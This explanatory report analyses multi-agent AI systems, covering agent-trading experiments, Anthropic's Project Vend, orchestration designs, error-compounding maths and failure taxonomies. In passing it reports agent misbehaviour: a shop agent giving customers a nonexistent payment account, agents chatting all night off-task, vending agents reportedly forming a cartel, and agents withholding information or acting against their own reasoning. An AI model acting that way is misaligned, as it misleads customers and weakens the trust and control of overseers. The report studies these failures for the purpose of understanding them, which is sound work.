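The protocols also leave open the harder questions of trust between companies. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* describes the agents that the protocol connects as "opaque", so a company cannot count on seeing how another company's agent reached its answer. Suppose a payroll company's agent tells the lender, in a correctly formatted message, that the applicant earns $3,400 a month. The format lets the lender's software read the message, but it does not establish whether the figure is true, whether the applicant agreed to its disclosure or who bears the loss if it is wrong.

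Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a separate standard, partly addresses the question of authority. It uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that agents initiate (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). A signed mandate can help show that a customer authorised a purchase, but not that the seller described the goods honestly. Contracts and the law still determine liability.

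### Agents that trade with each other

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace to test this kind of trade. Some agents represented customers, and others represented Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, that only some businesses offered. The customer's agent searched a list, questioned businesses, received priced proposals and paid for one without human approval.

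The researchers scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is the value of the order to the customer, which they set at twice its average price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If an order costs $20 on average, *V* is $40, and a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $15 to a restaurant without the outdoor seating she asked for loses $15.

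When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The commercial models did worse when the agents had to write their own keyword searches and sift through the results, but they still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. As the list grew from three results to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but its results did not improve.

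Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is the agents' strong tendency to accept the first proposal. Across the models, agents chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A borrower's agent with the same habit would take the first lender's rate even if a better one arrived a second later. Making agents wait for several offers or until a deadline might fix much of this, but the experiment did not test such a rule. Qwen3-14b, a small open model, made more basic errors about when to stop, sometimes quitting before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

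The exact figures may not apply to current agents, because these were 2025 models in a market with invented customers and no chance to learn from earlier purchases. The agents were free to choose their partners and prices, but they had only five kinds of action, and one central server ran the catalogue, carried the messages and handled the payments.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. A Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled in shared channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees. Software picked agents at random to take a turn, so even this market had a scheduler. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already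 owned, and the employees handed over the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market and honored the deals from only one. In two of the others, it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the mean price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant an even deal.

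The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and the stakes were small. Anthropic also says it would not recommend real deployments without human sign-off. Still, random assignment makes the effect of the model fairly convincing. If that effect carries over to credit, a borrower with a weaker agent than the lender's could pay a higher rate without noticing.

### Project Vend and the agent that managed another agent

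Anthropic has also let agents run a small shop, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month and used a single agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Claudius also announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days.

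Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company used newer models and better tools and added more agents. One of the new agents, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, ruled on financial requests and discussed strategy with Claudius in a private channel. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also gave away revenue.

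Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during this phase, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite the manager. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to lock in a price for onions delivered in January, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

The two agents also had no reliable way to end a conversation. Staff sometimes found that the agents had been messaging each other all night and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". By the agents' own count, one session lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. Stronger prompt instructions eventually fixed the problem.

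A vote on a name for the manager also went wrong. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a section of the company backed the name "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted the claim. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that a real employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Code that checked who could vote and what they were voting on would have prevented both errors.

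Anthropic considers fixed procedures among the most useful changes. Its staff prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the quotes became more realistic. A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, also worked well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. The shop always had some human review, since Claudius could not pay suppliers and had to check with a person before each purchase. Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and team over the same period, so the results cannot show how much any one change contributed.

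Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setup in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after buying things like a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, even though a second agent acted as its chief executive.

Models have since become much better at simulated shopkeeping. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finishes with $15,515 on average and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, compared with just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 when Andon Labs tested it. Claudius's weaknesses are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do alone. The benchmark does not test whether a manager agent helps them.

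Andon Labs also opened a physical shop in San Francisco, separate from Project Vend. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card, two human employees and a shop space costing $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a local news report from September that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Many new shops lose money at first, so it is too early to blame the agent.

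### "Autonomous" systems with a central coordinator

A system can start work without a user's request and still have an orchestrator. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes such a system from the business software company SAP. Sensor alerts, scheduled jobs and user messages arrive as a stream of events, and a component called the Task Manager turns them into tasks.

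For each event, a model decides whether to create a new task or add the event to an existing one, and gives it low, medium or high priority. Code checks the decision against set limits. Tasks then wait in a queue, and the orchestrator takes the one with the highest score, which depends on priority, age and progress so far. It finds suitable specialist agents, calls them through A2A and combines their answers. The specialists report back to the orchestrator, so this is the familiar pattern of a coordinator with workers, and the word "autonomous" in the title refers to how work begins.

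The researchers tested the design with simulated specialists in 208 scenarios based on SAP's business processes. They compared an orchestrator that draws up a full plan before calling any specialists with one that chooses its next calls as results come in. With 200 agents available, the Task Manager cut the average wait for urgent events from 305 to 79 seconds with the planning orchestrator and from 107 to 56 seconds with the step-by-step one. When several events concerned the same problem, it also raised the completeness of the answers from about 35% to 56–57%. A model scored completeness against expected answers, and invented additions did not lower the score.

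Finding the right agent was harder. On simple requests, which needed one to three specialists, completeness was 91–96% with fewer than ten agents available but 36–54% with 200. The groups contained different scenarios, so the number of agents may not be the whole cause of the difference. If it is a large part of the cause, peer agents would face the same difficulty whenever they looked for help.

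Dhanyamraju and colleagues also argue that specialist agents that hold the rules for their field, rather than the orchestrator, should judge whether a consequential action is safe. Actions that need approval still wait for an authorised person.

### The case for free coordination

One argument for peer agents is that they can share discoveries directly. Suppose the lender suspects a fraud ring behind 60 applications. Several agents can each follow a different lead, and when one finds a bank account that appears in four files, it can post the number for the others to use. If an orchestrator ran the investigation, the other agents would have to wait while the orchestrator read each finding and decided who needed it. This is slow when there are many findings and nobody can predict which ones will matter.

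Peers also avoid the central bottleneck. In SAP's test, a single orchestrator handled one task at a time, and urgent work could not interrupt it while it waited for a specialist's answer. Peers could start on the urgent task immediately. With peers, the lender would still depend on a registry or message board that could fail, and the agents would spend more time on messages. The lender could instead add orchestrators, but they would have to agree on which tasks come first.

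The case for coordination without a director is strongest between companies, where nobody has the authority to direct everyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much common governance their agents have. For example, a lender controls all of its internal agents. On a shared loan marketplace, lenders' and borrowers' agents would follow agreed rules, but no lender could change another's agent. On the open internet, agents may share no rules beyond the law and technical protocols.

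In that setting, the practical alternatives are to have a person on each side, use a form that one company imposes on the other, or make no deal. A borrower's agents could, at little cost, compare dozens of loan offers and ask about terms that no website lists. The lender can still run its side as a directed system, with a fixed minimum rate for its agent's offers and an independent check of the applicant's income.

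## How do errors build up across steps and agents?

The loan decision depends on many smaller results, such as the figures from nine documents and the choice of route. One wrong result can lead to a wrong decision, whether the results come from an orchestrator or a group of peers. Simple formulas show how quickly small error rates add up, but their assumptions often don't hold for real agents.

### A chain of steps

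Suppose a process has *n* steps, each right with probability *q*, and an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The process succeeds only if every step does, so its reliability is

*R* = *q*^*n*

If each step has a 98% chance of success, for example, the chance that every step succeeds is 82% for ten steps and 55% for thirty. To raise the thirty-step figure to 95%, each step could fail only about once in 585 attempts.

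Now suppose that a check after each step catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors. An error survives only if the step makes it and the check misses it, so

*R* = (1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))^*n*

If *d* is 0.8, also an illustrative figure, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%. A run of ten steps then succeeds 96% of the time, and a run of thirty steps 89% of the time.

A single check at the end that repaired 80% of the failed applications would, in theory, work equally well over ten steps. But the repair would be harder, because the check would have to identify which of the ten results was wrong. It would also come too late if one of the steps had already paid out the money.

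Checks can also introduce errors. If a check wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct results, each step is right with probability *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*d*. With the same illustrative figures and an *f* of 1%, ten steps succeed 87% of the time instead of 96%. If *f* is above about 1.6%, the lender would do better without the check. Correct results outnumber errors 49 to 1 in this example, so even a low rate of false alarms spoils many correct results.

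The formulas treat the steps as independent, but agents read one another's results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability estimate even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

An agent can also succeed more often than the formula predicts by noticing and correcting its own mistakes. The formula assumes that a run fails at the first error, but an agent that misreads a payslip can go back to it when a bank statement shows a different amount.

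### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may misread the same documents. Suppose the checker misses half of all errors because it shares them, and catches 80% of the rest. It then catches only 40% of all errors, and the ten-step process succeeds 89% of the time instead of 96%.

A second checker helps less than one might expect for the same reason. If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the errors and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss an error is

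*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

As an illustration, if two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.68, this rises to about 15%, which is not much better than one checker alone.

The correlation of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how often agents on the same model failed the same forecasting questions. The paper uses this correlation, *ρ*, to convert *N* agents into an effective number of independent forecasters, *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), which is about 1.4 for ten agents. A simulated market of ten agents answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, while one agent alone answered 70.2%. This difference is within the margin of error, so adding nine agents brought no measurable improvement. The paper tested open models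 from families such as Llama and Mistral, and the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 across the families it reports separately.

A checker from a different company may still make many of the same errors as the model it checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of "decision models" made many of the same grading errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's more expensive models.

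Question difficulty explains some of this agreement. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that many models fail on the same hard questions, so how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline. The cause matters to researchers who want to know whether models are too alike, but it matters less to the lender, because a checker that fails on the hard files is of little use there either way.

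Discussion between agents can make results worse. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents suppressed a correct view by criticizing it. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives limits on how far a gate with redundant approval can reduce errors, accounting for the correlation between those errors. The practical lesson for a company is to look for checks that fail in different ways. The lender's comparison of payslips with bank statements is a good check of this kind, even if the same model reads both, because a misreading would get through only if the model made matching mistakes on both documents.

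### Parallel workers

Some of the loan's steps run at the same time. Suppose four agents each read one document, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, which is 3.7 times the rate for one agent.

This ratio can never exceed the number of workers. The reason is a rule from probability theory called the union bound. If *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the events in which each worker makes an error, then

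P(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or … or *A*ₙ) ≤ P(*A*₁) + P(*A*₂) + … + P(*A*ₙ)

The sum on the right counts a file twice if two workers get it wrong, so it can be too high but never too low. With *n* workers and an error rate of *p* each, the sum is *np*. Four workers at 5% have at most a 20% chance of an error between them, no matter how their errors are related. If an experiment finds that using *n* workers multiplies the error rate by more than *n*, part of the increase must have another cause, such as agents misleading one another.

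The ratio compares four documents with one, so it does not mean that splitting up the work caused the extra errors. A single agent reading all four with the same accuracy would have the same four chances to go wrong.

If the four workers always failed on the same files, the chance of at least one error would be only 5%. This correlation makes it more likely that all four readings of a file are correct, but it also means that when one is wrong, they all are. A checker that compares the readings is then less likely to find a contradiction.

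A central orchestrator can check all results before combining them. If, for illustration, it catches and repairs 80% of the errors, each worker's error rate falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one error remains is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Peers that check one another could reach the same figure, but with an orchestrator nobody can skip the check, because every result has to pass through it.

### Average accuracy and consistency

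A hypothetical agent that scores 90% on a test might have a 90% chance of solving each case, or it might always solve nine cases in ten and never solve the tenth. The first kind of agent would solve a given case in all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). With the second kind, the lender could try to identify the type of case that always fails and send it to an underwriter.

A lender normally decides each application once, so average accuracy is still the right basis for estimating how many errors it will make. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats success on a single attempt as a central measure, since users want an agent to work without repeated requests. Consistency also matters, because two applicants with equivalent files should get the same answer, and one successful test of an inconsistent agent is weak evidence of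 how its next run will go.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The researchers then average this over all tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. For a task that an agent solves half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. The older measure suits programming, where tests can pick out the one attempt that works. It is misleading for customer service, where every customer gets only one attempt.

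In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customers. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. Each task has only one correct outcome, so software can check whether the final database is correct and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

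If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The much higher actual result means that the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company with a similar agent could therefore gain a lot by finding out which tasks it solves reliably.

Yao and colleagues also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong value in a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it made the wrong decision under the shop's policy, and in 19% it handled only part of the request. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that across repeated runs of the same task, agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (similarity score 0.87), but the values they entered were less consistent (0.69). Traces of a loan application may therefore show the right steps in every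 run but different income figures.

These τ-bench scores are out of date, since GPT-4o is far behind current models. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Other researchers have applied the pass^k criterion to newer models on different work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, counts a run as correct only if every decision in it is correct. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% in all three. On another group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task in all three attempts. GLM-5.3-Flash did not solve any of those tasks even once, so it failed there because of limited ability rather than inconsistency.

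Better models may be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on fault diagnosis. The share of cases solved in at least one run was only 2–7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. This is encouraging for companies that can afford the stronger model, though the study covers only one pair of models on one kind of task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cites other work in which gains in capability did not bring comparable gains in reliability.

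Small tests can mislead a buyer. With Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs of the same test, enough of a difference to change its ranking against another agent. Estimates of pass^k for a single task are even noisier. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90% and a company runs that task ten times, there is a 35% chance that all ten runs succeed, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 100%, and a 39% chance that nine succeed, which gives 20%. The true value is 43%. The company needs many tasks, several runs of each and a margin of error.

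### Fourteen ways in which teams of agents fail

The formulas give a system's failure rate but not the causes of its failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looks for these causes in traces of seven multi-agent frameworks running coding, maths and general tasks.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. System design accounts for 44% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%. Human experts developed the categories from 150 traces. Annotators who labelled traces independently reached an agreement of 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also built a language-model annotator to label traces at scale. The NeurIPS version of the paper comes with more than 1,600 annotated traces.

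The right-hand column below shows how the controls of a directed system, such as the lender's loop, would apply to each failure mode. Cemri and colleagues did not test these controls.

| Group | What the agent does wrong | Share of failures | What code in an orchestrator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% | Little, if following them takes judgement |
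| System design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Prevent it by limiting the agent's tools |
| System design | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Prevent it by recording which steps are finished |
| System design | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Prevent it by storing the case outside the model |
| System design | Does not know when to stop | 12.4% | Prevent it by ending the run |
| Misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Prevent it by resuming from the last saved step |
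| Misalignment | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | Little, except when a required field is empty |
| Misalignment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Little within a step |
| Misalignment | Withholds information | 0.9% | Require certain fields in every result |
| Misalignment | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Deliver the input and compare key figures |
| Misalignment | Reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% | Little, if the action is a permitted one |
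| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | Prevent it by requiring every step |
| Verification | Checks nothing, or only part of the work | 8.2% | Force a check, but not a good one |
| Verification | Checks the work wrongly | 9.1% | Little, if a model does the checking |

By this estimate, fixed code could prevent failure modes that account for about 41% of the failures and reduce another 11%. The remaining 48% depend on the model's judgement, so they can occur in both directed and autonomous systems. The 41% is an upper limit on the benefit, because a run that no longer repeats a step can still fail for another reason.

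The labels are less certain than an agreement of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems, and a fourth reviewed their work and chose the final label. All three fully matched the final label in 35% of cases, and none did in 19%. The standard was stricter than MAST's, since annotators also had to agree on the main cause and the exact place where the run went wrong. A company that reads its own traces can expect similar disputes about what caused a failure.

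Cemri and colleagues also found failures in runs that ended successfully. This is some evidence that a run can survive a wrong step, which the chain formula does not allow for. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that wrong checks separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, they occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the figures were 94% and 50%. The comparison does not prove that wrong checks caused the failures, because harder tasks might produce both.

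### What the fixes achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company and write programs together. It completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) at first, 11 (34.4%) with clearer instructions about each agent's role, and 13 (40.6%) with a changed workflow that included more checking. An improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain with so few tasks, and the best version still failed on 19. Similar changes to AG2, another framework, had mixed results. The researchers concluded that the failures need more sophisticated solutions.

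Neither repair fully tested fixed controls. *Maat* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which code checks every handoff for missing fields, contradictory names or figures, and agents that act outside their roles. The paper matches these checks to several MAST failure modes but describes the match as conceptual and does not claim to have solved those failures.

Typed outputs would also deal with formatting errors, which MAST does not list separately. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a small model and found that 22–57% of the errors, depending on the test, occurred because a model had not produced its answer in the required format. The format check in the lender's loop would catch such errors.

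MAST provides less evidence about what would happen without an orchestrator. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems studied for the taxonomy already shared an orchestrator and a workspace. An orchestrator alone therefore did not prevent agents from repeating steps or missing when to stop, so the benefit has to come from code that blocks repeated steps and makes agents stop on time.

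The same paper examines agents that keep their information private, as agents of different companies would. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations disappear from the MAST failure modes because they depend on a shared process. Other failures get worse, such as an agent not asking for clarification. New ones include capable agents that nobody discovers and choices between agents that depend on how their descriptions are worded. The lender's intake agent faced that last problem when two entries in its registry mentioned payslips.

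## Do more agents give better results?

A team of agents has more ways to fail than a single agent, but it may still do better overall. Researchers test this by comparing the team with a single-agent baseline. The comparison is fair only if both have the same model and tools and similar budgets. Otherwise, the team might win simply because it makes more model calls.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one set of tasks. The researchers, mainly from Google and MIT, published the study in December 2025 and have since revised it. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken.

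The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents: three agents worked separately, and software joined their answers without comparing them.
- Orchestrated team: an orchestrator divided the work among three agents and checked their results, for up to five rounds.
- Peers: three agents debated with one another for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directed the agents, who could also send one another some messages.

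The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change with three of the team designs. The study gives no average for peers on the command-line tasks, but its scores for individual models imply a small loss.

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrated team | Peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
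| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | Small loss | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, the orchestrated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The hybrid team gained 73.1% on the same task and lost 39.1% on crafting, the smallest loss of any team there. The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, but the standard deviation was 37.5%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

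Peers beat the orchestrated team on four of the six sets of tasks, including office work and web search. Their lead on those two was only three or four percentage points, and the command-line and software tests used 20 tasks per model. Still, these results don't support the idea that an orchestrator generally makes a team more accurate.

### Why financial analysis gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues use traces to explain the two extremes. In the financial trace, a single agent searched the web for news of a merger, then looked up company filings. From its third to seventh turns, it moved from source to source without covering enough of them. In the orchestrated team, one agent read the news and regulatory material, another searched the filings, and a third assessed how the merger would affect the business. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

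In the crafting trace, the task was to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. The single agent needed three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, listing the available materials to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team used much of its budget on messages, though the task needed hardly any.

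The researchers conclude that teams do well when the parts of a task are independent and badly when each step depends on the one before. The complexity score they give each set of tasks, from 0 to 1, doesn't separate these two cases. Financial analysis scores 0.407 and crafting 0.419, although their results are opposite. The score also partly reflects how badly teams performed, so it isn't independent evidence of why they did.

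The traces leave some doubt about the cause. The crafting team lost partly because its orchestrator split up a task that took only three steps, and a better orchestrator might have given the whole task to one worker. In finance, independent agents gained 57% without exchanging any messages, so about 70% of the orchestrated team's gain was possible without coordination. Some of the gain may also come from a higher turn limit. The single agent could take at most ten turns, while the settings for the orchestrated design allowed its three workers up to 45 in total.

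In the loan application, reading the nine documents resembles the financial task. The affordability check and the recommendation are more like the crafting task, because each needs the results of earlier steps.

### What coordination costs

The single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 11.4 in total (58% more), peers 26.1 (263% more), the orchestrated team 27.7 (285% more) and the hybrid team 44.3 (515% more). Kim and colleagues present these percentages as token overhead, but they match the increases in turns exactly, so they are better read as extra turns.

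The increase in tokens was probably smaller. The single agent achieved 3.1 times as much success per 1,000 tokens as the orchestrated team, 2.8 times as much as the peers and 5.0 times as much as the hybrid team. The orchestrated team and the single agent had almost the same average success rate (46.3% and 46.6%), so the team must have used roughly three times as many tokens.

This is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that budgets were matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Both figures can be right only if they cover different tokens, for example if one covers the model's reasoning and the other all the text that passes between agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also note that the study describes no token limit applied during each task. The teams may therefore have had more computing power than "matched"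 suggests, which would make their losses more striking and their gains less so.

The cost of extra tokens may not matter much to a lender. Suppose one agent costs $0.20 per loan application. A team that costs three times as much would add $0.40, which is negligible compared with the cost of a wrong decision on a $15,000 loan. The added cost would matter more to a company that answers millions of simple customer questions. Delay can also matter, because the customer has to wait while one agent waits for another's reply.

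Larger teams need disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

where *T* is the number of turns and *n* the number of agents. It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers fitted it to averages of designs with no more than four agents, so these are extrapolations. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning beyond three or four agents. Their test of teams of up to nine agents is less clear-cut. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peers running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

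### Do independent agents make 17 times as many errors?

One widely repeated result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 under an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that a team of independent agents fails 17 times as many tasks as a single agent. A single agent already failed about 53% of the tasks, so a team that failed every one would have only 1.9 times as many failures. The union bound from the previous section also rules out such a large increase in errors from three agents merely working side by side.

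The figures, estimated from the tokens in the traces, measure how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level ratio, the share of tasks the team fails divided by the share one agent fails, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from their average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for the orchestrated team and 0.98 for peers, so by this measure peers failed slightly less often than one agent.

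The trace-level factor also does not significantly predict success by itself (*p* = 0.66), but only in combination with the single agent's score. The study assigns each design one value and uses it for every set of tasks, so the factor cannot show whether a design spreads more errors in finance than in coding.

The study's counts of specific errors are better evidence for central checking. Single agents left out earlier information in 15.8–25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for peers and 8.3% for the orchestrated team. Coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who should do a task, occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% with peers and 12.4% with the hybrid design. A lender worried that agents might forget a bank statement has some reason to prefer an orchestrator, even though the orchestrated team completed no more tasks than one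 agent on average.

### The 45% rule

According to a rule of thumb from the same study, a team helps when one agent alone solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and hurts when one agent solves more. This is plausible because a stronger agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, while coordination still adds overhead.

The number comes from a regression, a formula that the researchers fitted to all 260 results. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

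0.040 − 0.236*s*

where *s* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at *s* = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second were exact, the turning point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is significant in a simple test (*p* = 0.004), but not after a correction for the fact that the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks (*p* = 0.105).

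Kim and colleagues report these checks and still call the effect their most robust finding. However, the coefficient that passes the correction is the one for the single agent's score by itself. It means that systems score higher on tasks that one agent already does well. This doesn't establish that teams stop helping above a certain level.

The full formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little.

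The formula is better at ranking designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. But for three newer models on web search (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it picked the hybrid design each time, while an orchestrated or peer team did best.

Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on 16 cases, each a different model on the software or command-line tasks, and report that it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. Each score came from only 20 tasks, so GPT-5 nano's rise from 5% alone to 35% in a team means it solved seven tasks instead of one. The check also used whichever of the four team designs did best, which a company cannot know beforehand. For the orchestrated design alone, the rule matches the published scores in 12 of the 16 cases, and two others are ties.

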